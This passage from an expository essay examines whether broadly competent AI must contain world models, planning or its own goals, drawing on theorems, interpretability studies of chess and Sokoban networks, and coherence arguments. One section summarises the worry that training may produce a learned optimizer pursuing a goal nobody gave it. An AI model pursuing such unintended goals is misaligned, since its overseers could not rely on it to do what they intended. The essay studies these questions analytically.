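Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt takes two steps (return to the door and push it, then get the required result), and the opening move takes one, so $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$. The final bound is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. For an event with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 (50 attempts) and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001 (5,000 attempts). Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers all the probabilities in the environment.

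The agent doesn't have to be very good. Even if its chance of success were only a hundredth of the best possible, the error would be at most 0.075 at depth 9,001. The agent must stay within its failure rate on every goal the procedure uses, but it doesn't have to do so on every goal of that depth.

The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If pushing the door breaks it one time in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability of breakage. A perfect agent would make the same choices at that depth if the probability were zero. An AI system's competence therefore may not show that it knows about unlikely disasters.

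Richens and colleagues relate their procedure to two better-known ones. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure covers the remaining case, inferring a world model from a policy and its goals.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from random actions, with ten agents for each amount. They then ran a simplified version of the procedure, which used only the agents' choices.

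The agents failed completely on some goals at every level of experience and goal depth, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such agents. But they did fairly well on average, and the procedure still worked. The average error for the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For the least experienced agents it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had learned the probabilities badly and longer goals only revealed their mistakes more precisely.

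I'd be wary of reading much more into this experiment.

The agents planned with explicit models that Richens and colleagues had built into them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model even from an unreliable agent, but it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals are all about the very next state can be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the goal is to turn on a light with a single press. If both buttons work equally well, an agent that always presses the left one is perfect whether they work 20% or 90% of the time, so nobody could work out the figure from its choices. If one button works better, the agent's choice shows which one, but not how well either works.

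The agent therefore needs to rank its actions by their immediate results, but it doesn't need a world model in the sense of the first theorem. It needs one when it has to evaluate sequences of events, because the chances then depend on the actual probabilities and not only on how those probabilities rank.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its results have their own conditions.

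For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could answer every either-or goal by tossing a coin. The chances of the two totals add up to 1, so a coin toss succeeds half the time. That is always at least half as good as the best choice, yet the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the door. Below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier total whenever the gap is large enough. The recovered probabilities are somewhat less precise than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 attempts, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 rather than 0.075.

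The result for hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the robot can't tell whether it is at the door or whether the door has opened. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its opening move, the robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door as often as it needs to. It may achieve the goal without ever realising it. It only has to know which total is more likely, and it still needs the probability to work that out.

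The result would not hold if the goals referred to what the agent can observe. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could achieve every achievable goal of that kind without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising the agent for taking a long time might also make the result false.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can ask for the door either to open on the first attempt or to stay shut on each of the first $s$ attempts, instead of asking for a total out of ten. With a 30% door, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and of four is 0.24, so a perfect robot bets on the failures when $s$ is three and on the opening when $s$ is four. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. As the depth $n$ increases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\frac{\log n}{n}$, which is faster than the $\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$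 of the original bound. The proof covers agents that don't randomise, and imperfect ones must have a failure rate below one half.

### Causes

A related theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is about agents that must adapt to changes in the environment instead of new goals. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a causal model.

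Performing well in unfamiliar conditions requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in one unchanging environment. For example, suppose each state of an environment records whether there is a fire and whether an alarm is ringing. To plan there, an agent needs to know how likely each combination is after each action. It doesn't need to know whether fires set off alarms or alarms start fires, because the same probabilities are almost always compatible with both. But if someone disconnects the alarm, an agent that believes alarms start fires will wrongly expect the fires to stop. A definition of superintelligence that requires good performance in unfamiliar conditions therefore implies more about what the system knows than one that only requires achieving many goals in familiar conditions.

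### Information without a mechanism

The procedure recovers the world model from the agent's policy alone. A lookup table with the same policy, built like Block's conversation machine, would contain the same world model. We could look up the robot's first action for each value of $k$ and read off 30%, although the table never calculates anything about doors.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the policy contains a model, and explicitly don't claim that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else. Since a network's internal activity determines its policy, the information must be present in that activity too, but it could take almost any form. The theorem applies equally to a robot that stores the number 0.3 and calculates the chances when it receives a goal, and to one that stores only the points at which to switch, such as three out of ten and fifteen out of fifty,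 without representing the probability as such.

The proof uses so few goals that a lookup table covering them could be fairly small. The experimental environment has at most 500 combinations of state, action and possible outcome. With 50 values of $k$ for each, a table of 25,000 opening moves would be enough, together with a simple routine for getting from any state to any other. A complete table covering all goals would be impossibly large. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that could achieve all of them would have to compress its knowledge somehow.

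The small table also shows that a system can contain a world model without being able to use it. Someone who extracted the probabilities from the table could use them to plan for new goals, but the table itself has no entry for a new goal and so can't respond to it.

The theorem still places a real constraint on any agent that meets its conditions, even though it leaves the algorithm open. Other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires, but those beliefs could be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues instead recover the environment's true probabilities. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents is correct if it means that such agents need this information. It doesn't follow that they must have a separate component that simulates the world. Part of the confusion comes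 from the term "world model". Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and sometimes to policies.

### Good routes without a good map

Experiments on trained networks show how well a system can perform without an accurate model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. The street map had 4,580 intersections, but the networks saw only lists of directions such as "north" and "east". One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route 97% of the time when given pairs of intersections it had not seen together.

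Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the map. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in the same ways, so a network that keeps track of the current location should treat them alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, and a network trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

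They also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The problem appeared in practice when Vafa and colleagues added detours. Replacing 1% of the first network's turns with other legal turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

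These findings don't contradict the theorem. A given turn in Manhattan always leads to the same place, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. Any agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore reveal a perfect street map. The taxi networks don't meet those conditions, because they accept only one kind of goal, getting from one place to another. The network with more varied training was also better at telling locations apart, as one would expect if broader competence requires a better model. But it handled very frequent detours even though its implied map was still incoherent, so a system can look broadly competent and still fall well short of the theorem's conditions.

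Vafa and colleagues give a simple example of how good performance can mislead. In a version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Success at the next step requires very little knowledge here, as it does for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

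### Good orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

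They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and the distance under Newton's law, but it did badly. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the model's predictions. Each sample produced a different and nonsensical law. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

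They trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not necessarily the full position.

The orbit network isn't a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' theorem either. The theorem is about choosing actions, and the network only predicts. Even if the theorem applied to the network, it would require only accurate information about what happens next, which the network has for orbits. That information needn't be a short general law. A collection of special rules that gave the right probabilities would satisfy the theorem as well as Newton's law would.

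Later work suggests that the failure depended on details of the training. The original network divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins, and a transformer initially treats even neighboring bins as unrelated. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers can learn Newton's model if their design encourages them to treat space as smooth and to concentrate on the recent past. Transformers given a long stretch of the past learn a model like Kepler's, based on the shape of the whole orbit, while those given a short stretch learn one like Newton's, based on local forces. Networks that predict the same orbits can therefore contain different models of them.

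Researchers are still discussing how to test for such models. The taxi networks' scores depend on the probability threshold above which a continuation counts as accepted by the network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such thresholds by searching for sequences on which the network makes errors.

### Would a superintelligence meet the conditions?

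Definitions of superintelligence cover long projects, so the theorem's exception for immediate outcomes rarely applies. However, the definitions compare a system with people, while the theorem compares it with the best possible agent. This difference may not matter much for goals like the one about the door. A person who knows roughly how often the door opens will usually choose the right total, and a system that does at least as well will have a failure rate well below 1. But the definitions require success in only "nearly" every domain, and the theorem implies nothing about the domains in which a system fails.

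The assumptions about the environment are harder to satisfy. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage, such as a patient's death in surgery, that would prevent further attempts. It also gives the agent unlimited time, whereas Genewein and colleagues' definition sets a deadline. A version of the theorem may well hold for irreversible environments with time limits, but these proofs don't establish it.

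Brooks's position also remains partly defensible. The either-or goals force the robot to commit before it has tried the door. If it could push the door fifty times first, it could start with no knowledge and still choose well, as long as it remembered the results. A superintelligence could likewise begin a task knowing little and learn quickly. It would need the information in advance only when it had to commit before it could experiment, as with a spacecraft that can't be recalled or a drug trial that could kill people.

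Richens and colleagues also conclude that if an agent can't learn how some domain behaves, because it is too unpredictable or there is too little data, nothing guarantees that the agent will succeed at long-term goals there. It would have to learn as it went along, and the speed of its interactions with the world would limit how fast it learned.

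## Does broad competence require planning, search or goals of the system's own?

A system can contain accurate information about its environment without using that information to plan. Planning means predicting where different courses of action would lead and choosing between them, so it is a kind of search. In a short 2019 post originally titled "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?", Scott Garrabrant asked whether capable systems have to work in some such way. Roughly, a system behaves like an agent if it steers events towards a particular outcome in many different circumstances. On one definition he suggested, it has the architecture of an agent if it contains a model of the world and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

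### Garrabrant's conjecture

A giant lookup table can behave exactly like an agent without weighing any options. Garrabrant didn't count it as a direct counterexample to the claim that such behavior requires an agent-like architecture, because almost every possible table is useless and the only way to find a good one may be to use an agent-like architecture. Block's conversation machine, for example, doesn't deliberate, but its programmers did when they worked out what Aunt Bertha would say.

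Garrabrant therefore proposed a longer conjecture. If a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last possibility covers cases such as a short program that prints every possible table without any planning. Anyone who wants a good table still has to find it among the others. Garrabrant thought that a probabilistic version of the conjecture might have a chance of working. It could set aside flukes such as Block's tapes created by cosmic accident.

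The conjecture becomes harder to test as it covers more of a system's causal history. Some digger wasps repeat the same routine each time they meet the same stimulus. They fit the conjecture only if natural selection counts as search and the surroundings of ancestral wasps count as a world model. The conjecture could also be true of a superintelligence that never plans, if some planning went into making it.

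### Attempts to turn the conjecture into a theorem

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asked for a stronger result, about the system itself. He wanted a proof that any system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. He defined a search process as a component that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a solution. It does not have to list and evaluate every action, but almost no information can pass between it and the rest of the system except the problem and the solution.

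Wentworth would give no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these components, so the good regulator theorem would not qualify. He also would not accept a disproof about arbitrary programs, because real agents and environments have much more structure. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a solution.

In the comments, Alex Flint described an algorithm that would be hard to divide up in this way. It starts with a plan, samples several possible models of the world, and scores how good each model is. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each model, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and repeats the process. Flint argued that the algorithm would reach the same plan as a system that first models the world and then plans, though usually with more computation, and that the algorithm's overall picture of the world would not be stored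 anywhere in its memory. This is an objection to Wentworth's separate components, but a much weaker objection to the claim that competence requires planning, since the algorithm plainly plans.

Another of Flint's examples suggests why an efficient system might separate its world model from its planning. A central computer sends out simple robots every day, then builds more robots like the ones that collected the most of some resource. This process is slow, and it's hard to say where it keeps a world model or makes a plan. To speed it up, an engineer could train the computer to predict how well a robot would do and have it search for promising designs before building any. The faster version has an obvious world model and search process. A deadline like the one in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence might therefore favour such an architecture, although Flint suspected that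 it was only one of several ways to organise information for action.

Wentworth called results of the kind he wanted selection theorems. They would describe which agents a selection process such as evolution or training tends to produce. His earlier *Selection Theorems* (2021) had set out the programme by asking what kind of thing a goal or a world model is. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to pin down what a theorem about agent structure would say. Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Imagine running every possible policy in every environment of some large class for $t$ steps. We keep only the policies whose performance falls short of the ideal by no more than $\delta$ and whose descriptions are at most $n$ bits long. The limit on length removes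 giant lookup tables. The hope is that every policy $\pi$ that remains would satisfy

$$\mathrm{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, \delta, n)$$

where $\mathrm{struct}$ measures how much agent structure a policy has, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the test becomes more demanding.

The environments would have to vary a lot. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall would always reach the end. The larger difficulty is that nobody has defined $\mathrm{struct}$. Altair wrote that the project had neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a precise statement that could be true or false. Dovetail, the research group Altair belongs to, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*. The group thinks a negative answer would also be useful, since it would mean a system could perform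 well across many environments without the structure that makes agents dangerous.

### What the proven theorems cover

The theorems that researchers have proved are about information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies the least demanding case, an agent with one fixed goal. The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and the agent always takes the same action in a given state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. If we know nothing about the environment beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another. Learning which policy is best therefore gives us exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

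With 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities. So an agent that performs perfectly at a single task can carry very little information about its world, and it can run on a table with 20 entries. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show how an agent implements its world model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents facing many tasks need a certain kind of memory to perform well on average. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens on 90% of pushes in one and on 10% in the other. An agent should bet that the door will open in the first corridor and that it won't in the second. If the agent's memory is in the same state in both corridors, it has to bet with the same probabilities in both, so it will often be wrong in at least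 one. To keep its failure rate on such bets low, the agent must therefore remember which corridor it entered.

Nayebi makes this precise for agents that choose at random. If the better of two complementary bets succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, it falls short of the best achievable success rate by a fraction

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

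For a bet that succeeds 65% of the time, $m$ is 0.15, so an agent that falls 5% short can choose the wrong side at most about 11% of the time. Nayebi also shows that tasks in separate blocks select for a corresponding separation of information inside the agent. He adds that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between states if its performance on its goals never depends on the difference.

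These results go further than showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, because they also show what the agent's memory must distinguish. But they don't require the agent to compare possible futures. A system of fixed rules would satisfy them if it updated its memory correctly and made the right bet in each memory state.

### AIXI and the difference between a definition and a mechanism

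AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, looks like evidence that perfect intelligence consists of planning. Marcus Hutter defined its choice of action at step $k$ as

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$ stands for an action, $e$ for the observation and reward the environment sends back, $r$ for the reward alone and $m$ for the last step the agent considers. The final sum covers every program $q$ that would produce everything AIXI has observed so far, followed by the imagined future. Each program is weighted by its length in bits, $\ell(q)$, and shorter programs count for more, as in the Legg-Hutter score. In effect, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and responses in every computable environment that fits its experience, then takes the first step of the best plan.

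Even with two actions and two possible responses at each step, a 20-step plan has $4^{20}$ branches, about a trillion, and each requires a sum over infinitely many programs.

But the formula only specifies which action to take, not how to find it. Similarly, "the tallest person in the room" describes someone by comparison, but anyone who already knows who that is can point them out without measuring people. An agent that took the same actions as AIXI would get the same score even if it never considered possible futures.

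In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define an alternative to AIXI that relies much less on planning and much more on learning. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it then behaved as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Choosing actions this way should improve its future behaviour, which should in turn improve the estimates. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and inherits its maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence.

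So an agent can reach the top score without AIXI's exhaustive search through plans. But Self-AIXI still compares its immediate options, and it is no more practical to build than AIXI. Neither agent is evidence of what happens when memory and time are limited.

### Why training might produce search

The best-known argument that limited resources favour search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. They asked when training would produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective represented inside the network.

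Their main reason for expecting search was that it is compact. A chess program that looks ahead needs the rules, a way of evaluating positions and a short routine for trying moves, while one that plays equally well from memorised responses may need an enormous number of them. If training favours simple solutions, and the tasks are so varied that memorised responses would take up too much room, training should tend to find search.

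Hubinger and colleagues also offered a simple model. Suppose training can do a total amount of useful work $P$, spread over $N$ kinds of task. It can improve the responses to each task directly, or it can build a general search routine that contributes $x$ to every task and costs $f(x)$ to build. The best value of $x$ is the one that maximises

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Direct improvements are divided among the tasks, while the search routine helps with all of them. As an invented example, suppose there are $P = 100$ units to allocate and the search routine uses $x^2$ of them. With two kinds of task, the best choice is $x = 1$, which leaves 99 units for direct improvements. With twenty, the best choice is $x = 10$, and all 100 units go into the search routine.

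This explains why breadth might matter, but it ignores the overlap between skills for different tasks. A system that learns arithmetic for accounting can also use it in engineering, so improvements needn't be divided so strictly between tasks. A large collection of shared skills might do most of what the search routine does. Nobody knows how to measure the resources $f(x)$ that search requires in a real network, and it could require too much to be worthwhile.

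Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged a pressure in the opposite direction. Search takes time whenever the system acts, so training that rewards quick answers favours responses worked out in advance. A network can also be trained to give the results of planning as fast responses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches through possible moves during training and adjusts its network to predict what the search will choose. After enough training, the network's first guess contains much of what the search would have found.

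### Chess without a search program

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far this compilation can go. They used Stockfish 16, a strong chess program that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, a simple program uses the network to rate every legal move and chooses the highest-rated one.

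The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, without any program for exploring sequences of moves. Comparing moves to choose the highest-scoring one is search in a minimal sense, but the surrounding software never looks beyond the next move.

Making the network took a lot of search, though. At a twentieth of a second each, 15 billion estimates would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. This is what Garrabrant's longer conjecture would lead us to expect, since the planning is in the player's causal history.

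The network evaluated individual moves very well but didn't always carry out a plan. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it rated several moves as almost certain wins and switched between them, because it had no memory of what its previous move was meant to achieve. Sometimes it failed to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

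We can't infer what happens inside a network from the absence of a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also from 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a different transformer, from the program Leela Chess Zero, with its usual search switched off. Leela's network receives a position and produces a move in a single pass. The researchers gave it puzzles in which the right move works only because of what the player can do on the following turn.

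The researchers altered the network's internal activity at one square at a time and measured how much this harmed its choice of move. The square the player would move to on its following turn, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple program to read the player's following move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time in positions where the network favoured a single line of play.

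Changing the activity changes the choice, so this is better evidence than a correlation. It shows that the network uses information about a future move, but not that it compares alternative lines, and Jenner and colleagues didn't claim that it does. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found signs that the same network considers several sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it did so varied greatly between positions.

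Leela's network learned from games played with search, so it could have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner that its developers supplied. The Sokoban studies come closer to ruling this out.

### A planner that nobody programmed

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network trained on this game. "Model-free" means that the developers gave the network neither a model of the game nor a planning routine. It learned from rewards alone, although its design let it process each position several times before moving.

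Bush and colleagues trained simple programs to read, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions map the network's plan. The map changed as the network processed the position, with paths growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a path that would not work. When the researchers inserted a different plan into the activity, the network often carried it out. The plans also improved when the network had extra processing time before moving, and this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the plans did.

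In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. They found that particular parts of the network's memory store future pushes in particular directions, and that learned connections extend a path one square at a time. The network also has a primitive form of backtracking: when a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over.

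Ordinary training can therefore produce real planning, even when it isn't designed to. But this planner's connections represent what happens when someone pushes a box one square, and it can't accept problems about anything other than Sokoban. It doesn't meet Wentworth's definition, which requires a component that handles a broad range of problems. A superintelligence could conceivably contain thousands of such narrow planners, use a general one, or combine a general planner with precomputed responses for familiar situations.

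### Language models and the software around them

People disagree about which of these descriptions fits language models. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) proposes that the models mostly combine a huge number of simple learned heuristics, with little general-purpose search. One of its arguments is that a model writes one token at a time, and a token carries only about ten bits, which seems too little to pass on the state of an elaborate search. One commenter replied that later tokens can also draw on the model's internal activity at earlier ones, which carries far more information. Others pointed out that humans also rely on shallow heuristics most of the time. Another suggested that evolution rewards general abilities because it tests an adaptation over a whole lifetime, while training favors local tricks because it adjusts a network to do better on each example.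 These arguments are mostly intuitions. There is evidence that language models sometimes plan, for instance when they choose a rhyme before writing the line, but it doesn't settle how general the planning is.

A system made of simple parts can still search. Every computer is made of parts that do almost nothing individually, and a language model that writes out one approach, finds an error and tries another is searching, whether or not it also searches while producing each token.

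The search may also happen outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical language-model agent, in which the user's goal arrives as text and the model proposes an action. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next action. It also controls when the process stops. A harness could prompt a model for fifty designs and keep the one that passed the most tests. The whole system would then search even if the model inside it did not. Definitions of superintelligence usually apply to the whole system, so meeting one doesn't show which part does the planning.

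### Goals that come from outside

A system can also plan without having goals of its own, meaning aims it pursues regardless of what it is asked to do. A route planner finds the best way to whatever address a user enters, but it has no destination of its own. Wentworth's search process is similar because it receives its problem as an input.

Tests of competence supply goals from outside the system. In the Legg-Hutter framework the environment sends the rewards, in Richens and colleagues' theorem the agent is given each goal, and a benchmark sets the questions. High scores show that a system can pursue the goals it is given, but it could achieve them without having any goals of its own.

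Long projects do require intermediate goals. A system that spends a year designing a power station has to choose some, such as getting data about the site, and return to them after interruptions. Without a lasting record of what it is trying to do, it will drift as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network did. But that record could be a text file in the harness, which the project's owner could delete when the work was finished.

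Hubinger and colleagues worried that training could produce a system with a goal that nobody gave it. If training produces a network that searches, the search needs some standard for choosing between plans, and training only ensures that this standard leads to good results on the training tasks. A robot trained in mazes where the exit is always green might learn to look for green things. It would find every exit in training but ignore a red one. This argument is about how certain training methods can go wrong, and it doesn't imply that a system needs a goal of its own to be competent.

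### Do coherence arguments show that a superintelligence must have goals?

Decision theory offers a more direct argument that competent systems have goals. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader can keep swapping the same three fruits with it until it runs out of money. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent which avoids such losses must act as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts this way if its preferences meet certain conditions. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't waste resources, so many people have concluded that it would behave like a maximiser with a goal.

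In the 2018 essay *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior*, Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion is nearly empty. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if it makes exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise. We can define such a function for every possible pattern of behaviour, including that of the flipper and the counter in the toy games. So if utility can depend on the whole history of the world, saying that an agent maximises utility rules out no behaviour. That claim becomes informative only if we also assume something about what the agent cares about, such as money or the final state of the world.

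Defenders of coherence arguments can reasonably add that assumption, because the systems are supposed to be useful. Katja Grace argued in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021) that an agent with conflicting preferences will tend to lose things it wants, so it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent when it notices the conflict. That seems right for an agent that already wants things and can change itself, but the twitching robot has no such reason to change.

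In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument. He argued that the theorems people cite assume most of the conditions that the threat of losses is supposed to justify. He stressed one of these conditions, completeness, which requires the agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against a new piano. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding ten dollars to either wouldn't settle the choice. A trader might get the agent to swap Rome plus ten dollars for the piano, then the piano for Rome without the ten dollars, leaving it with something it definitely likes less than what it had at the start. The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up Rome plus ten dollars,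 it keeps the piano. It still has no complete ranking, and so no single utility function.

Wentworth and David Lorell defended a version of the older view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. All the members could often expect to do better by agreeing in advance to accept some losses in return for larger gains elsewhere, and a committee that kept making such agreements would come to act as if it had a single utility function. Whether a real system would do this depends on whether it can make binding commitments and on how training shapes it. Thornley's rule shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without coming to act as if it had a single utility function.

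Even if the defenders are entirely right, the internal architecture remains open, because a lookup table can have perfectly coherent preferences. For this reason, Wentworth gives coherence theorems no credit towards solving the agent structure problem. According to *Selection Theorems*, we similarly learn "very little about embeddedness or world models or internal architecture" from the committee version.

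## Do systems with equal scores work the same way inside?

Theorems about competence mostly leave the algorithm open, so finding out how a particular system works requires examining it. Its outputs alone can be useless for this. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for every recurrent network (one whose signals can loop back) and any number of steps chosen in advance, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs after that many steps. In one example, no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that point could distinguish the two networks, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct one after about 17 trials.

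### How researchers establish a mechanism

The usual method, as in the chess and Sokoban studies, is to find a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent something, alter it and check whether the system's behaviour changes as the researchers predicted.

He and colleagues applied this method to 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Suppose a network has read 1, 0, so the count is odd. In a separate run it has read 1, 1, so the count is even. The researchers copy the activity of a few units from the second run into the first, then let the first run continue with another 1. Without the copied activity, the network should answer "even". If it now answers "odd", those units probably carry the information about the count.

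All 30 networks were 100% accurate. For each one, He and colleagues looked for the smallest group of units whose transplant worked more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also tested six language models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Attention heads are components that determine which earlier words a network draws on. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three of them to carry the answer, while five models of the same design needed only two. These results show that networks vary in how they spread information, which is a smaller difference than using another algorithm.

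An explanation that passes such a test may not be the only correct one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several sets of components, and even several algorithms, can each validly explain the same network.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition starts again at zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with a limit of 59, and found two different algorithms in networks that were all perfectly accurate.

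Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle. With a limit of 12, each number is 30 degrees further around than the one before. To add 10 and 3, a network represents 10 as the point at 300 degrees, with coordinates $(0.5, -0.866)$, and 3 as the point at 90 degrees, with coordinates $(0, 1)$.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using a standard rule from trigonometry:

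$$x = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.866) \times 1 = 0.866$$

$$y = 0.5 \times 1 + (-0.866) \times 0 = 0.5$$

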